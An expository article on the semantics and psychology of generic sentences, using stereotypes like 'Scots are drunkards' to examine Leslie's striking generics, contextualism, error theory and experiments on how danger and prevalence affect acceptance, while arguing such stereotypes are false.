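# Stereotypes expressed as generics: the striking and quasi-unique readings of claims like "Scots are drunkards"

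## What a generic sentence says and leaves unsaid

A generic is a sentence that makes a general claim about a kind or group without a word such as "all", "most" or "some" to show how many members it covers. "Tigers are striped" and "ticks carry Lyme disease" are generics. People constantly use generics about each other too, and many stereotypes take this form, such as "women are vain", "liberals are stupid" and "Scots are drunkards". Linguists and philosophers have studied generics for more than half a century, mainly because it is hard to state what makes one true.

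"Scots are drunkards" is hard to paraphrase with "all", "most" or "some". If it meant that all Scots are drunkards, one sober Scot would refute it, yet people who repeat it know that sober Scots exist. If it meant that most are, a survey of Scottish drinking could settle the matter, but the people who repeat it don't seem to think they need one. If it meant only that some are, it would be true but no longer an insult, because the same is true of the Danes, the Welsh and any other sizeable nation.

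The subject of the sentence, "Scots", is a bare plural, meaning a plural noun with no article or number word in front of it. Quantifiers are words such as "all", "most" and "some" that indicate prevalence, the share of a group's members that have the quality. Prevalence can be written as P(quality | group), the probability that a member of the group has the quality.

A bare plural does not always make a generic. "Tigers are on the front lawn" is about some particular tigers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* distinguishes the two uses by replacing the subject with a wider term. "Tigers are on the lawn" implies that animals are on the lawn, but the generic "Tigers are striped" does not imply that animals are striped. By this test "Scots are drunkards" is a generic, since nobody would infer from it that Europeans are drunkards. In a 1977 dissertation, the linguist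 Greg Carlson separated predicates for passing states ("is drunk", "is on the lawn") from predicates for lasting ones ("is intelligent", "is a singer"), and argued that a bare plural tends to get its general sense from the lasting kind. "Are drunkards" is of the lasting kind, so "Scots are drunkards", unlike "Scots are drunk", could not be a remark about tonight's party.

### Why prevalence does not settle the matter

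Carlson also noticed that a generic doesn't answer the question "how many?". If someone asks how many ravens are black, you can say "all of them" or "most of them", but "ravens are black" is an odd reply. The standard examples below illustrate the same point with numbers. The shares are rough, and the verdicts are the usual ones in the literature.

| Sentence | Members that have the quality | Usual verdict |
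|---|---|---|
| Tigers are striped | nearly all | true |
| Ducks lay eggs | mature females only | true |
| Ducks are female | about half | false |
| Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus | under 1% | true |
| Books are paperbacks | over 80% | false |
| Humans are right-handed | over 90% | false |

Two common variants, "mosquitoes carry malaria" and "Canadians are right-handed", get the same verdicts as their counterparts in the table. No cut-off for the share of a kind that must have the property reproduces these verdicts. A cut-off low enough to make "mosquitoes carry malaria" true also makes "books are paperbacks" true, and one high enough to make "Canadians are right-handed" false also makes "ducks lay eggs" false. The two sentences about ducks are the hardest to explain with a cut-off. Every duck that lays eggs is female, so at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs, yet people accept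 "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female". A generic is also not short for a sentence with "usually" in it, because "books are usually paperbacks" is true but people reject "books are paperbacks".

These verdicts began as theorists' own judgements. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) surveyed people on standard examples from the linguistic literature and found that they endorsed at least some of them less than theorists had assumed. This is a problem for particular examples more than for the puzzle, because one generic that people accept at low prevalence and one that they reject at high prevalence are enough to rule out a fixed threshold.

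### The silent operator

Most linguists place the problem in a word that nobody pronounces. An adverb such as "usually" links two conditions: in "ravens are usually black", the first picks out the things under discussion (ravens), the second gives the quality (black), and the adverb fixes how regularly the two go together. A plain generic appears to have the same structure with the adverb missing. Semanticists therefore put a silent operator, Gen, in the gap:

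Gen x [Raven(x)] [Black(x)]

Carlson at first preferred a simpler operator that worked on the predicate alone, but dropped it in 1989 because of sentences like "typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific". This sentence can mean that typhoons in general start there, or that the area is one where typhoons form. An operator with two slots can produce both meanings because it can generalise over either typhoons or situations in that part of the ocean. A few philosophers do without Gen. David Liebesman argued in 2011 that "tigers have stripes" ascribes stripes directly to the kind, much as "dinosaurs are extinct" ascribes extinction to a kind rather than to any single dinosaur. This view has trouble with "cats lick themselves", which means that each cat licks its own body, not that cats lick cats.

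Writing "Gen" into the structure leaves open what Gen means. One family of theories appeals to what is normal. Nicholas Asher, Michael Morreau and Francis Jeffry Pelletier proposed that a generic is true if each member of the kind would have the quality were things to go as normally as possible for that member. This handles albino tigers well but, as Sarah-Jane Leslie (2007) pointed out in *Generics and the Structure of the Mind*, it handles ducks and mosquitoes badly. A normal drake lays no eggs and a normal mosquito doesn't carry the West Nile virus, so the theory would sooner predict that "mosquitoes don't carry the West Nile virus" is true. Pelletier and Asher answered that "ducks lay eggs" is tacitly about female ducks only. But if listeners can narrow the subject to females whenever it helps, "ducks are female" should be true too, and narrowing it to males could make "ducks don't lay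 eggs" true as well.

The linguist Ariel Cohen proposed a probabilistic account, on which a generic is true if a random member of the kind is more likely than not to have the quality, or more likely to have it than a random member of the alternative kinds. (For "ducks lay eggs", only ducks that reproduce in some way are counted.) Cohen added that the condition must hold in every salient subdivision of the kind, because otherwise "chickens are female" would be true, since over 80% of chickens are hens. Leslie objected that this requirement makes "lions have manes" false, because lionesses have none.

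A more recent model, which Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman published in 2019, keeps the idea of a threshold and gives up on fixing it. The listener starts with expectations about how common a quality is across comparable kinds. On hearing the generic, the listener learns only that the prevalence p lies above some unknown threshold θ, and updates accordingly:

P(p | generic) ∝ P(p) × P(θ < p)

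In most animal kinds almost no members lay eggs, and in a few kinds about half do. Someone who hears "robins lay eggs" therefore correctly revises their estimate from "probably none" to "about half", which makes the sentence worth uttering. For "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", the starting expectation is so close to zero that even a tiny prevalence makes the sentence informative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the model predicts people's endorsements very accurately. The model implies that how much drinking a listener reads into "Scots are drunkards" will depend on how much drinking that listener expects of other nations.

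Leslie instead sorted generics by how the quality relates to the kind. In majority generics, most members just happen to have the quality ("barns are red", "cars have radios"). Characteristic generics ascribe a quality that belongs to the nature of the kind ("tigers have stripes", "ducks lay eggs"). Striking generics ascribe something dangerous or appalling, and very few cases are enough to support them ("mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", "sharks attack swimmers"). "Scots are drunkards" looks like a striking generic.

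"Books are paperbacks" still needs explaining, because most books are paperbacks and the sentence should count as a true majority generic. Leslie suggests that it matters how the exceptions differ. A book that is not a paperback is a hardback, and a person who is not right-handed is usually left-handed. These exceptions have a definite quality of their own, and accepting the generic feels like overlooking them. An uninfected tick, by contrast, merely lacks the disease. If Leslie is right, a sober Scot may be more like the uninfected tick than the hardback, and so hardly count against the claim. The suggestion still needs more experimental work.

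The sorting rests on a view about the mind. Theorists can define "all" in a line but have never agreed on a definition of Gen, and no known language has a spoken word for it, yet children use generics well before they use quantifiers. Leslie concludes that children do not learn a rule for generics. Infants of twelve months already generalise from a few instances to a category. In Leslie's view, generics express that early, automatic habit, and speakers use a word like "all" to tell listeners to depart from it. A 2002 experiment by Hollander, Gelman and Star fits the proposal. They asked three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults questions such as "are fires hot?", "are all fires hot?" and "are some fires hot?". The older participants changed their answers with the wording. The three-year-olds gave the same pattern of answers to all three forms, and it matched the older participants' answers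 to the bare question. The three-year-olds did know the words "all" and "some", because they coped with them when asked about four crayons in front of them. Evidence about how children process sentences cannot by itself establish when a generic is true, but it makes it likely that adults, too, accept or reject generics by a quick habit of generalising and seldom by estimating prevalence.

### Stereotypes in generic form

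A stereotype here is a belief that ascribes a quality to a social group without specifying how many of its members have it. *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (Allaway, Taneja and colleagues, 2023), a study of how software might answer prejudiced remarks, treats stereotypes as generics and splits each one into a group ("Scots"), a relation ("are") and a quality ("drunkards"). A program can then negate the relation or substitute another group to build a reply to a particular stereotype.

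Some linguists have proposed that generics in general express stereotypes, so that "sharks attack bathers" would describe sharks as people commonly imagine them. But popular belief can be wrong, and "snakes are slimy" is false even if many people believe it. Similarly, the drunken Scot is a stock figure of jokes, but that is no evidence that "Scots are drunkards" is true.

Counterexamples do little to weaken the generalisation either. Because the sentence contains no quantity, a speaker who meets a teetotal Scot can agree that this one does not drink and go on believing it. The social psychologists Robert Abelson and David Kanouse observed in 1966 that people accept some generalisations on little evidence but, once they have accepted them, take them strongly. Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg showed the second of these effects in 2012 with an inoffensive example. People gave similar estimates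 of how many ducks are female and how many lay eggs, but when told only that Quacky is a duck, they were more willing to agree that Quacky lays eggs than that Quacky is female. Having accepted that ducks lay eggs, they were more confident about a single duck than their own estimate of prevalence supported. The same pattern can harm Scots, because a listener might accept "Scots are drunkards" on the basis of a few loud drunks and then expect the next Scot they meet to be one.

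"Scots are drunkards" has at least two readings, so it is not entirely clear what a listener who accepts it has accepted. On the striking reading, it means that a few alarming cases show that Scots in general are disposed to drunkenness, whether or not a given Scot ever drinks. On the quasi-unique reading, it means that Scots are distinctly more likely than other groups, such as the English, to be drunkards.

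The striking reading comes from Leslie, who used "Scots are violent drunkards" as an example in 2017. Allaway and colleagues, including Leslie, shortened the example and added the quasi-unique reading, and they assume that every stereotype in their study has both. Leslie's earlier work describes a stricter version of the quasi-unique reading. With the stress on the first word, "*mosquitoes* carry the West Nile virus" means that it is mosquitoes that carry it, and a listener could object that deer ticks do too. Without that stress, the sentence allows that ticks also carry the virus. The quasi-unique reading is weaker than the stressed one because it allows that there are English drunkards and requires only that they be distinctly less common than Scottish ones.

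When a language model writes a generic about a group, readers have to infer how many members it covers and which reading is meant, and they may interpret it differently than the model would. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret research conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and found that their interpretations differed.

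## The striking reading: from a few alarming cases to a whole group

People accept "sharks attack bathers" and "tigers eat people", even though very few sharks attack bathers and hardly any tigers eat people. Yet they would stop accepting "barns are red" if only one barn in ten were red. Leslie explains the difference by how the mind deals with danger. Leslie's *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017) applies the same explanation to prejudice against social groups. On this account, a person comes to believe "Scots are drunkards" on its striking reading in a few quick steps, probably without noticing any of them.

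### From one act to a group

Suppose a man with a Glasgow accent gets very drunk on a night train and starts a fight. A passenger who had no opinion about Scottish drinking now has one vivid example, but too little evidence to tell how common heavy drinking is among Scots.

The passenger generalises anyway, by the early, automatic habit that Leslie regards as people's default way of generalising. People will generalise from very few cases if they already know what sort of fact to expect. Every animal species has its own noise, diet and way of reproducing, so someone who hears one unfamiliar animal bark can tentatively conclude that the whole species barks. Leslie calls noise, diet and the like "characteristic dimensions". People also generalise from very few cases if the fact is horrifying or something they would want to be warned about. For other facts, such as the colour of barns, they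 generalise only if most cases fit.

Leslie cites two findings that suggest this habit does not come from learning a language like English. Goldin-Meadow, Gelman and Mylander (2005) studied congenitally deaf children who had never been exposed to a spoken or signed language and had made up their own gestures. These children produced generic gestures about as often as hearing children produce generic sentences. The linguist Daniel Everett reported that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has generics but no quantifiers, and that "panthers eat people" is true in it although very few panthers do. The Pirahã case bears more directly on danger, but it is weaker evidence because Everett's claims still needed independent confirmation when Leslie wrote.

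The passenger must also link the fight to some category. The man on the train is a Scot, but he is also a European, a rail passenger and perhaps a plumber. An infected mosquito also belongs to several categories, yet people do not accept "insects carry the West Nile virus" or "animals carry the West Nile virus". Leslie proposes that people settle on a category that predicts the danger well, which requires that the members lacking the quality at least be disposed to have it. "Mosquito" meets this condition because uninfected mosquitoes can carry the virus. "Accountant" is not a good predictor of murder, so if an accountant or two commit murder, people regard them as exceptions and conclude nothing about accountants in general.

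The passenger presumably thinks of Scots and not of plumbers because the passenger already believed that nationality is more fundamental to a person than occupation. The fight produces the stereotype only when combined with an earlier belief that Scots share a nature. This belief is a form of essentialism, the view that members of a group have a common inner nature that explains how they behave.

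In settling on "Scots", the passenger also assumes that all the other Scots are disposed to do the same, even those who have never done it. This assumption is hard to refute by observation, because a disposition need not show itself. A glass can be fragile and never break, and a determined believer can maintain that a Scot who has been sober for forty years is still disposed to get drunk.

The account is less clear about the last step, how the passenger judges the next Scot they meet. In 2007 Leslie denied that striking generics support conclusions about individuals. Told that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus and that Buzzy is a mosquito, few people would conclude that Buzzy carries it. Leslie argued that people draw such conclusions only when they also believe that all normal members of the kind have the quality, and nobody believes that about mosquitoes and the virus. But prejudice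 does seem to affect how people judge individuals. For example, someone who accepts "Muslims are terrorists" may well become wary of the Muslim in the next seat.

The two observations are compatible if the conclusion about the individual is about a risk. People can swat Buzzy because it might carry the virus, without believing that it does. Someone who swats a harmless mosquito loses almost nothing. Someone who avoids a harmless person may also lose very little, but the person avoided can lose a job or a flat.

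Leslie conjectures that people generalise so hastily about danger because of evolution. An ancestor who fled from every tiger after hearing of one attack would have lost a little time, while waiting for better data could have been fatal. Natural selection would then have favoured minds that generalise from very few cases when the quality is dangerous. The two mistakes do differ in how much harm they cause, but this explains caution better than it explains belief. A person can keep away from all tigers because one in a thousand might attack, without thinking anything about what tigers in general are like. Leslie still needs to explain why evolution would have produced the general belief as well as the caution.

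### When a striking generic is true

So far this is an account of how people come to accept a generic. Leslie also stated in 2007 how the world must be for one to be true. "Ks are F" is true if any exceptions merely lack F, like the uninfected tick, and if the following holds:

- where F lies on a characteristic dimension for Ks, some Ks are F;
- where F is striking, some Ks are F and the others are disposed to be F;
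- in all other cases, the majority of Ks are F.

Leslie revised the list in 2008. The later version, quoted in Ralston's *Reconceptualising the Psychological Theory of Generics* (2024), replaces "the majority" with "almost all". It also requires that, for artefacts and social kinds, a quality on a characteristic dimension be the function or purpose of the kind. The condition for striking qualities stayed the same.

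The restriction on social kinds matters for "Scots are drunkards". People may expect every nation to have its own food and drink, much as every species has its own diet. Under the 2007 conditions, a few heavy drinkers might then make the stereotype true, just as a few egg-laying ducks make "Ducks lay eggs" true, even if heavy drinking were not alarming. The 2008 version rules this out because drinking is not the function of Scots as a social kind. A listener might still reason this way, and would then accept the stereotype for reasons unrelated to danger.

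Leslie does not offer these conditions as the meaning of the silent operator Gen, and explains why by comparison with colour. Some philosophers think that to be red is to look red to standard observers in standard conditions. Even if they are right, a child can understand "Bob is red" without having thought about standard observers. Similarly, a swimmer can understand "sharks attack bathers" without having any views about dispositions.

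The condition for striking qualities also involves no comparison with other kinds. Leslie makes this point against Ariel Cohen's probabilistic account with an imaginary case. Suppose fleas carried the West Nile virus at a higher rate than mosquitoes and multiplied until they vastly outnumbered all other insects. A random mosquito would then be no more likely to carry the virus than a random insect, but it would still be true that mosquitoes carry it. Similarly, on the striking reading, how much the English drink doesn't affect whether "Scots are drunkards" is true.

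Whether a striking generic is true depends partly on what "disposed" means. For mosquitoes, Leslie takes it to mean that the uninfected ones are capable of carrying the virus. If capability were enough in general, "accountants are murderers" would be true, because accountants are as capable of murder as anyone else. If "disposed" meant having a regular tendency, "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" would be false, because most mosquitoes never carry it.

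The condition needs something between the two. One candidate is that whatever explains the few cases must be present in the rest of the kind. Infected mosquitoes have the virus because they fed on infected birds, and an uninfected mosquito would have caught it from the same meal. An accountant who commits murder probably does so because of jealousy or debt, which other accountants don't share just by being accountants. This condition fits Leslie's remark that the murdering accountant is no guide to the nature of accountants in general. It also gives a fair test for the man on the train. If he drank because he had lost his job, his drinking is no evidence about other Scots.

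### Why "Muslims are terrorists" is false

If "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true because a tiny share of mosquitoes carry it, it seems that "Muslims are terrorists" should be true as well. Only a tiny share of Muslims are terrorists, but terrorism is at least as alarming as a virus. This is a problem for anyone who accepts the sentence about mosquitoes for that reason but rejects the one about Muslims.

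Leslie answers that the few cases make the sentence true only if the other members of the group are disposed to have the quality, and Muslims in general are not disposed to commit terrorism. Leslie notes that people who defend the sentence routinely argue that something in the doctrine of Islam instils this disposition in its followers. This is modest evidence for the account, because defenders would be expected to argue about numbers if the sentence were about prevalence.

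According to the 2017 paper, people who accept such sentences mistakenly believe that a racial, ethnic or religious group has an essence, as if it were an animal species. They therefore take the acts of a few members to reveal a disposition that all members have by nature. The corresponding belief about mosquitoes is roughly correct, because they share a biology that lets any of them pick up the virus. Social groups have no such shared nature, so one member's terrible act is no evidence of what the others are disposed to do. Wodak and Leslie similarly argue that when a father makes a generic remark about black people to his children, he communicates that black people are essentially different from white people.

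The error lies in what someone concludes about other Muslims from those who have committed acts of terrorism. A person could know exactly how many have done so and still make this error.

Leslie's diagnosis works best against people who think a group is violent by nature, and less well against the defenders who blame doctrine. A disposition can have a source other than an inner nature. Military training, for example, disposes recruits to obey orders, though recruits do not share an essence. So saying that Muslims have no essence doesn't quite answer someone who says that Islam trains its followers for violence. The answer to that claim has to be factual. Well over a billion people grow up with some version of the religion and almost none of them become terrorists, so the explanation for those who do must lie mainly in something the others do not share.

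### Whether drunkenness is alarming enough

Leslie's examples of striking qualities include carrying a deadly virus, mauling children and eating people. Drunkenness is milder, since most drunks are a danger mainly to themselves.

In the 2017 paper, Leslie contrasts murderers, who need to kill only once to count as murderers, with worriers, who have to worry repeatedly. Leslie takes this as a sign that people judge individuals as they judge kinds, generalizing from a single act if it is horrifying but only from repeated acts if they are harmless. By this rough test, "drunkard" belongs with "worrier", because a man has to get drunk regularly, not just at his sister's wedding, to be a drunkard.

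The test isn't very good, because words for people also follow other rules. Someone who writes one book is an author, for example, even though writing a book isn't horrifying. But the test does suggest that people don't ordinarily treat drunkenness the way they treat murder.

In Leslie's original example, "Scots are violent drunkards", the word "violent" makes the claim alarming. Allaway and colleagues dropped that word, which may have removed what made the sentence a clear case of a striking generic. The shorter sentence can still alarm some listeners, who may hear a threat in "drunkards" if they grew up with a violent drinker. Others will hear only an unflattering remark about a habit, with nothing in it to trigger hasty generalising.

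"Scots are drunkards" is false whether or not drunkenness counts as striking. If it does, the sentence is false because Scots in general have no disposition to drunkenness. If it doesn't, the sentence would require almost all Scots to be drunkards, and far fewer are. The classification still matters for explaining why people accept the sentence. If drunkenness does not alarm them, a few frightening cases explain their acceptance poorly, and there must be another explanation, such as an expectation that every nation has its typical vice or a comparison with other nations.

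### Are striking generics true at all?

Leslie's solution assumes that "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true. The philosopher Rachel Sterken rejects this assumption and holds that striking generics are false, however natural they sound. Her view is an error theory, which explains people's acceptance of the sentences as a mistake. It avoids the problem about terrorists because, if both sentences are false, nobody has to find a difference in dispositions between mosquitoes and Muslims.

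If Sterken is right, many well-informed people are wrong. An entomologist who knows that only about 1% of ticks carry Lyme disease will still tell hikers that ticks carry Lyme disease, and will not take it back when someone mentions the figure. Ordinary mistakes tend to disappear once people have the facts. Sterken could reply that some illusions persist even then, just as two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. But it is not obvious how to tell a persistent illusion about a sentence from a correct understanding of it.

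Sterken (2015), in *Generics in Context*, also argues against the idea that a theory of generics has one thing to describe. Sterken compares Gen to the word "that", which has a simple rule of use but refers to different things on different occasions. On Sterken's view, Gen likewise expresses different generalisations on different occasions. These can differ in the range of members they cover (all actual ones, say, or only normal ones) and in the share of members they cover. Plunkett, Sterken and Sundell (2023) call this view contextualism about generics.

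One of Sterken's examples comes from the philosopher Bernhard Nickel. Dobermans are born with floppy ears, which breeders then cut to a point. "Dobermans have floppy ears" is true in a lecture on evolution but false in a conversation about breeds. Another example, closer to a stereotype, is "Frenchmen eat horsemeat". It sounds true in a conversation about the odd things that different nations eat, but false among nutritionists who want to know what is wrong with the French diet.

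Sterken supports this with two tests. If one person says in the first conversation that Frenchmen eat horsemeat and another denies it among the nutritionists, it would be wrong to report that they disagree about whether Frenchmen eat horsemeat, which suggests that they mean different things. The second test adds "typically". "Typically, Frenchmen eat horsemeat" is arguably false in both conversations, so the change seems to come from the silent operator and not from something that would affect any generalisation. Sterken accepts that the first test is controversial and the second fallible.

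Practical interests can also change whether a generic sounds true. Suppose that every Supreme Court justice happens to have an even social security number. "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would normally still sound false, because the pattern is a coincidence. But Sterken's informants accepted it in a scenario where two friends were planning a party at which the guests' numbers had to add up to an even total. Avoiding danger is a practical interest too, so a contextualist could say that "sharks attack bathers" is true for a swimmer deciding whether to go in and false for a biologist describing how sharks spend their time. Leslie's striking generics would then be one effect of context among many and would not need a condition of their own.

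Contextualism may work less well for "Scots are drunkards" than for "Frenchmen eat horsemeat". Suppose a comedian uses the sentence about Scots in a routine about national vices, and a doctor tells students that Scots are not drunkards, because most of them drink moderately or not at all. If the sentence behaved like the one about Frenchmen, the two would not be disagreeing, but many people would probably say that they are. A possible reason is that the comedian's audience hears a claim about what Scots are like, not just about some of them, and the doctor's figures count against that claim. Contextualism also makes it easy for anyone the doctor challenges to retreat by saying afterwards that they only meant the weaker claim.

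### A theory of truth or a theory of acceptance

Ralston proposes instead that Leslie has described the mental shortcuts people use to judge whether generics are true, and has mistaken them for the conditions that make generics true. Ralston finds it surprising that the truth of a sentence about sharks should depend on whether people find a quality striking. If it did, the truth of "Scots are drunkards" could in principle vary with the listener, since the brewer's case shows that listeners differ in whether they find drunkenness striking.

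Ralston's main argument is that people's verdicts are too unreliable to build a theory of meaning on. In a 2013 survey by Prasada, Khemlani and colleagues, people rated generics from −3 (definitely false) to +3 (definitely true). "Books are paperbacks", a standard example of a false generic, received an average of 0.21. Even "plants are ferns" averaged 0.04, so a theory that followed these ratings would wrongly count it as true. People's verdicts also mix up what a sentence means with what they believe about the world. Two people who agree on what would make "ships have sails" true can still disagree about whether it is true, because one thinks that most ships have sails and the other does not.

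This seems the most useful way to take Leslie's account of stereotypes. The steps that lead from the fight on the train to "Scots are drunkards" explain how someone could come to believe it, whether or not striking generics are ever true. The false belief in essences explains the acceptance equally well. But Ralston's version gives up a ready explanation of why "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true and "Muslims are terrorists" is false. A separate theory of what generics mean would have to explain that.

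Leslie could accept a good deal of this. In the 2007 paper, Leslie already denied that the conditions were part of the meaning of Gen. Ralston expects Leslie to be sympathetic, because a later encyclopedia article by Leslie and Lerner separates the psychological account from analyses of Gen. Leslie can also reply to Sterken's contextualism that a default way of generalising can be sensitive to what people are talking about, and Ralston reports that Sterken does not regard Leslie's theory as a competitor to contextualism. Leslie can answer the objection that generics have nothing in common by pointing out that the conditions already list quite different cases, united, if by anything, by the habit of mind behind them.

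That last reply needs psychological evidence that a single habit leads from generics to stereotypes. In *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues argue that several recent studies cast doubt on the supposed special connection between generics and stereotypes.

The claim about dispositions is the easiest part of Leslie's account to test. Suppose entomologists found that only a rare mutant strain of mosquito could carry the West Nile virus. If Leslie is right, people who learned this should stop saying "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" and start talking about the mutants. If alarm alone makes people accept the sentence, they should keep saying it, since the virus would be as deadly as before and just as many mosquitoes would carry it.

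## Experiments on danger, prevalence and acceptance

Leslie's account also makes a prediction that is easier to test than the one about mutant mosquitoes. If danger makes people generalise hastily, they should accept a generic about a dangerous quality on weaker evidence than one about a harmless quality. Because people already have opinions about sharks and ticks, psychologists have mostly tested this with invented animals, or invented qualities of real ones, and told people how common each quality is.

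### Weak evidence and strong conclusions

Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman provided the model for later experiments in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications* (2010). They gave adults two tasks. In one, people read, for instance, that 30% of lorches, an invented animal, have purple feathers, and judged whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true. In the other, people read only the generic and estimated what percentage of lorches had purple feathers.

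People sometimes called the generic true when only 10% of lorches had the feathers. But those who started from the generic took it to cover about 95% of lorches, a figure that Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) repeat in a later study of children and adults. So a speaker who knows that three lorches in ten have purple feathers can say "lorches have purple feathers" in good faith, and a listener can conclude that nearly all of them do, without either misusing the language.

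Mirabile and colleagues later measured how acceptance rises with prevalence. In one experiment, 321 adults judged sentences such as "Galapagos stag beetles have a venom-filled sting" true or false after reading what share of the beetles had one. Acceptance rose steeply as prevalence increased from 0 to 25%, and levelled off near 100% once prevalence reached about 40%. At 50% prevalence, participants had an estimated 98% chance of accepting a generic about a harmless quality.

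That number is surprising, given that people reject "ducks are female". Leslie's suggestion about exceptions may explain the difference, because a drake has a definite quality of its own, being male, whereas a beetle without a sting merely lacks a sting.

The gap between acceptance and inference may not be unique to generics. Cimpian and colleagues compared generics only with sentences containing "most", which can hardly be true when only 10% of a group has the property. Sentences with "typically" or "often" are closer in meaning to generics and might show a similar gap. This matters little to someone worried about stereotypes, since a listener who overestimates how much Scots drink is misled even if other sentences would have had the same effect.

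### Jumpy the tick

The experiment with Quacky the duck also tested what people conclude about individuals when the quality is dangerous. *Generics, prevalence, and default inferences* (Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg, 2009) is an early report of that work. In the experiment, 29 online volunteers were asked to suppose, for example, that Jumpy is a tick, and then to rate "Jumpy carries Lyme disease" on a scale from −3 (confident that it is false) to 3 (confident that it is true), where 0 meant that they couldn't possibly tell. In another part, they judged the matching generics, such as "ticks carry Lyme disease". A separate group of 17 people estimated how common each quality was.

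| Kind of generic | Example | Estimated prevalence | Accepted the generic | Agreed about the individual | Mean rating for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic, one sex only | Ducks lay eggs | 64% | 85% | 74% | 1.7 |
| Majority | Cars have radios | 70% | 80% | 72% | 1.5 |
| Striking | Ticks carry Lyme disease | 33% | 75% | 53% | 0.7 |
| Usually rejected, common quality | Canadians are right-handed | 60% | 43% | 36% | 0.6 |
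| Usually rejected, uncommon quality | Rooms are round | 17% | 20% | 13% | −0.3 |

The figures are averages over ten items of each kind. People thought the striking qualities were about half as common as qualities like right-handedness in Canadians, yet they were about equally confident in ascribing either kind to an individual. If only estimated prevalence mattered, they should have been much more confident in ascribing qualities like right-handedness.

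The two averages are close, but the answers were distributed differently. More than half of the answers about ticks and the like were on the "true" side, against 36% for right-handed Canadians and the like. For the averages to be so close, more people must also have firmly denied that Jumpy carries the disease, so people disagreed about Jumpy more than they hedged. Many who were asked about the Canadian probably said that they couldn't tell.

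Volunteers who accepted a striking generic agreed with the conclusion about the individual 65% of the time, while those who rejected it agreed only 15% of the time. Khemlani and colleagues conclude that accepting a generic disposes people to ascribe the quality to any given member of the kind. However, they didn't ask the 29 volunteers for their own estimates of prevalence. Someone who believes that most ticks carry Lyme disease will accept the generic and will also suspect that Jumpy the tick carries it, and in that case the belief about prevalence explains both answers.

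The estimate of 33% matters as much as the conclusions about Jumpy. About 1% of ticks carry Lyme disease, but ordinary people seem to think that such qualities are far more common. A person who accepts the generic and believes that a third of ticks are infected has not generalised from 1%. Mirabile and colleagues raise the possibility, which they connect with Sterken's error theory, that such generics are false and people accept them because they overestimate the prevalence. Danger may cause the overestimate, for instance because people hear about infected ticks so often.

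Leslie claimed in 2007 that few people would conclude from "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" that Buzzy the mosquito carries it. In an experiment she co-authored, however, about half the answers to questions of this sort did draw the conclusion about the individual. A weaker form of her claim still holds, since people drew weaker conclusions from striking generics than from majority ones. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* (Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall, 2019) reports a similar result with invented kinds. Children and adults were less ready to extend a striking quality than a neutral one to a new member of a kind. Danger therefore does not seem to strengthen the conclusion about an individual, though people may still draw a stronger one than the true prevalence supports.

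### How much danger adds

Cimpian and colleagues also tested whether danger makes a generic easier to accept. People accepted generics about dangerous or distinctive qualities more readily than similar generics without those connotations, mainly at low prevalence. But Mirabile and colleagues point out that average judgments of the low-prevalence generics about striking qualities were only just on the "true" side.

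Lin Bian and Cimpian repeated the experiment in *Generics about categories and generics about individuals* (2021) and again found that danger increased acceptance of generics, but the effect was smaller. According to Mirabile and colleagues, participants in that study did not, on average, regard low-prevalence generics about dangerous qualities as true.

Mirabile and colleagues then measured the effect in three experiments with preregistered hypotheses and analyses. In the first, 329 adults saw two grids of 25 animals each, one for each of two Galapagos islands. The drawings showed harmless qualities, such as a bird's red head, while a red cross marked animals with a dangerous quality. Participants rated how "assertable" a generic about each island's animals was. Making the quality dangerous raised the ratings about as much as making it three or four percentage points more common.

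Participants might have stopped paying attention to what the red cross stood for, so in the second experiment 289 adults instead read descriptions that made the danger obvious. For example, they read that the stag beetle's sting "causes your skin to turn black and die from necrosis". Participants rated these animals as dangerous, but the effect on assertability was about the same size as before.

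Because "assertable" is an unusual word, the third experiment asked participants whether the generics were true or false. Danger raised acceptance as much as an increase of almost ten percentage points in prevalence would. At low prevalence, however, participants were still no more likely to accept a generic about a dangerous quality than to reject it. The published coefficients imply that, at a prevalence of 12%, roughly 40% of people would accept the generic if the quality was harmless and close to 50% if it was dangerous.

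An effect of this size can't explain why people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease". If danger raises acceptance as much as ten extra percentage points of prevalence, a generic about a dangerous quality that 1% of a kind have should be about as acceptable as one about a harmless quality that 11% have, and most participants would reject that. Yet when the same researchers asked 199 people about five familiar generics describing rare but alarming qualities, between 47% and 96% accepted each one, so the familiar examples must have something that the invented ones lack.

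Mirabile and colleagues suspect that experience matters, since people meet many more rottweilers than tigers. Inflated estimates of prevalence could also explain much of the difference. Leslie might answer that the invented examples don't frighten participants, since someone reading about a beetle on a distant island in a paid online survey knows they are not in danger. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can't ethically frighten people the way a shark attack would.

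### Danger at three levels of prevalence

Dangerous qualities in real examples are usually distinctive too. Sharks bite more swimmers than other fish do, and mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus more often than other insects. People who accept generics about these animals might be responding to the danger, to the contrast with other kinds, or to both. In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) varied danger and distinctiveness separately. Their study is a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data.

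After exclusions, the participants were 175 Dutch-speaking psychology students in Belgium. They imagined that a team of astronauts had observed pairs of alien groups on distant planets. On each of 18 trials, a student saw a table showing how many members of two groups, say Toabos and Ackeps, had some quality, followed by a generic such as "Toabos sleep under trees". The student rated how justifiable the generic was as a conclusion from the data, from −3 (very unjustifiable) to 3 (very justifiable). About 75%, 50% or 25% of the group named in the generic had the quality, and the share in the other group was about 20 percentage points lower, the same or about 20 points higher. Half of the qualities were dangerous. A pilot study with 373 other students had helped the researchers choose names without strong associations and qualities that were clearly dangerous or clearly harmless.

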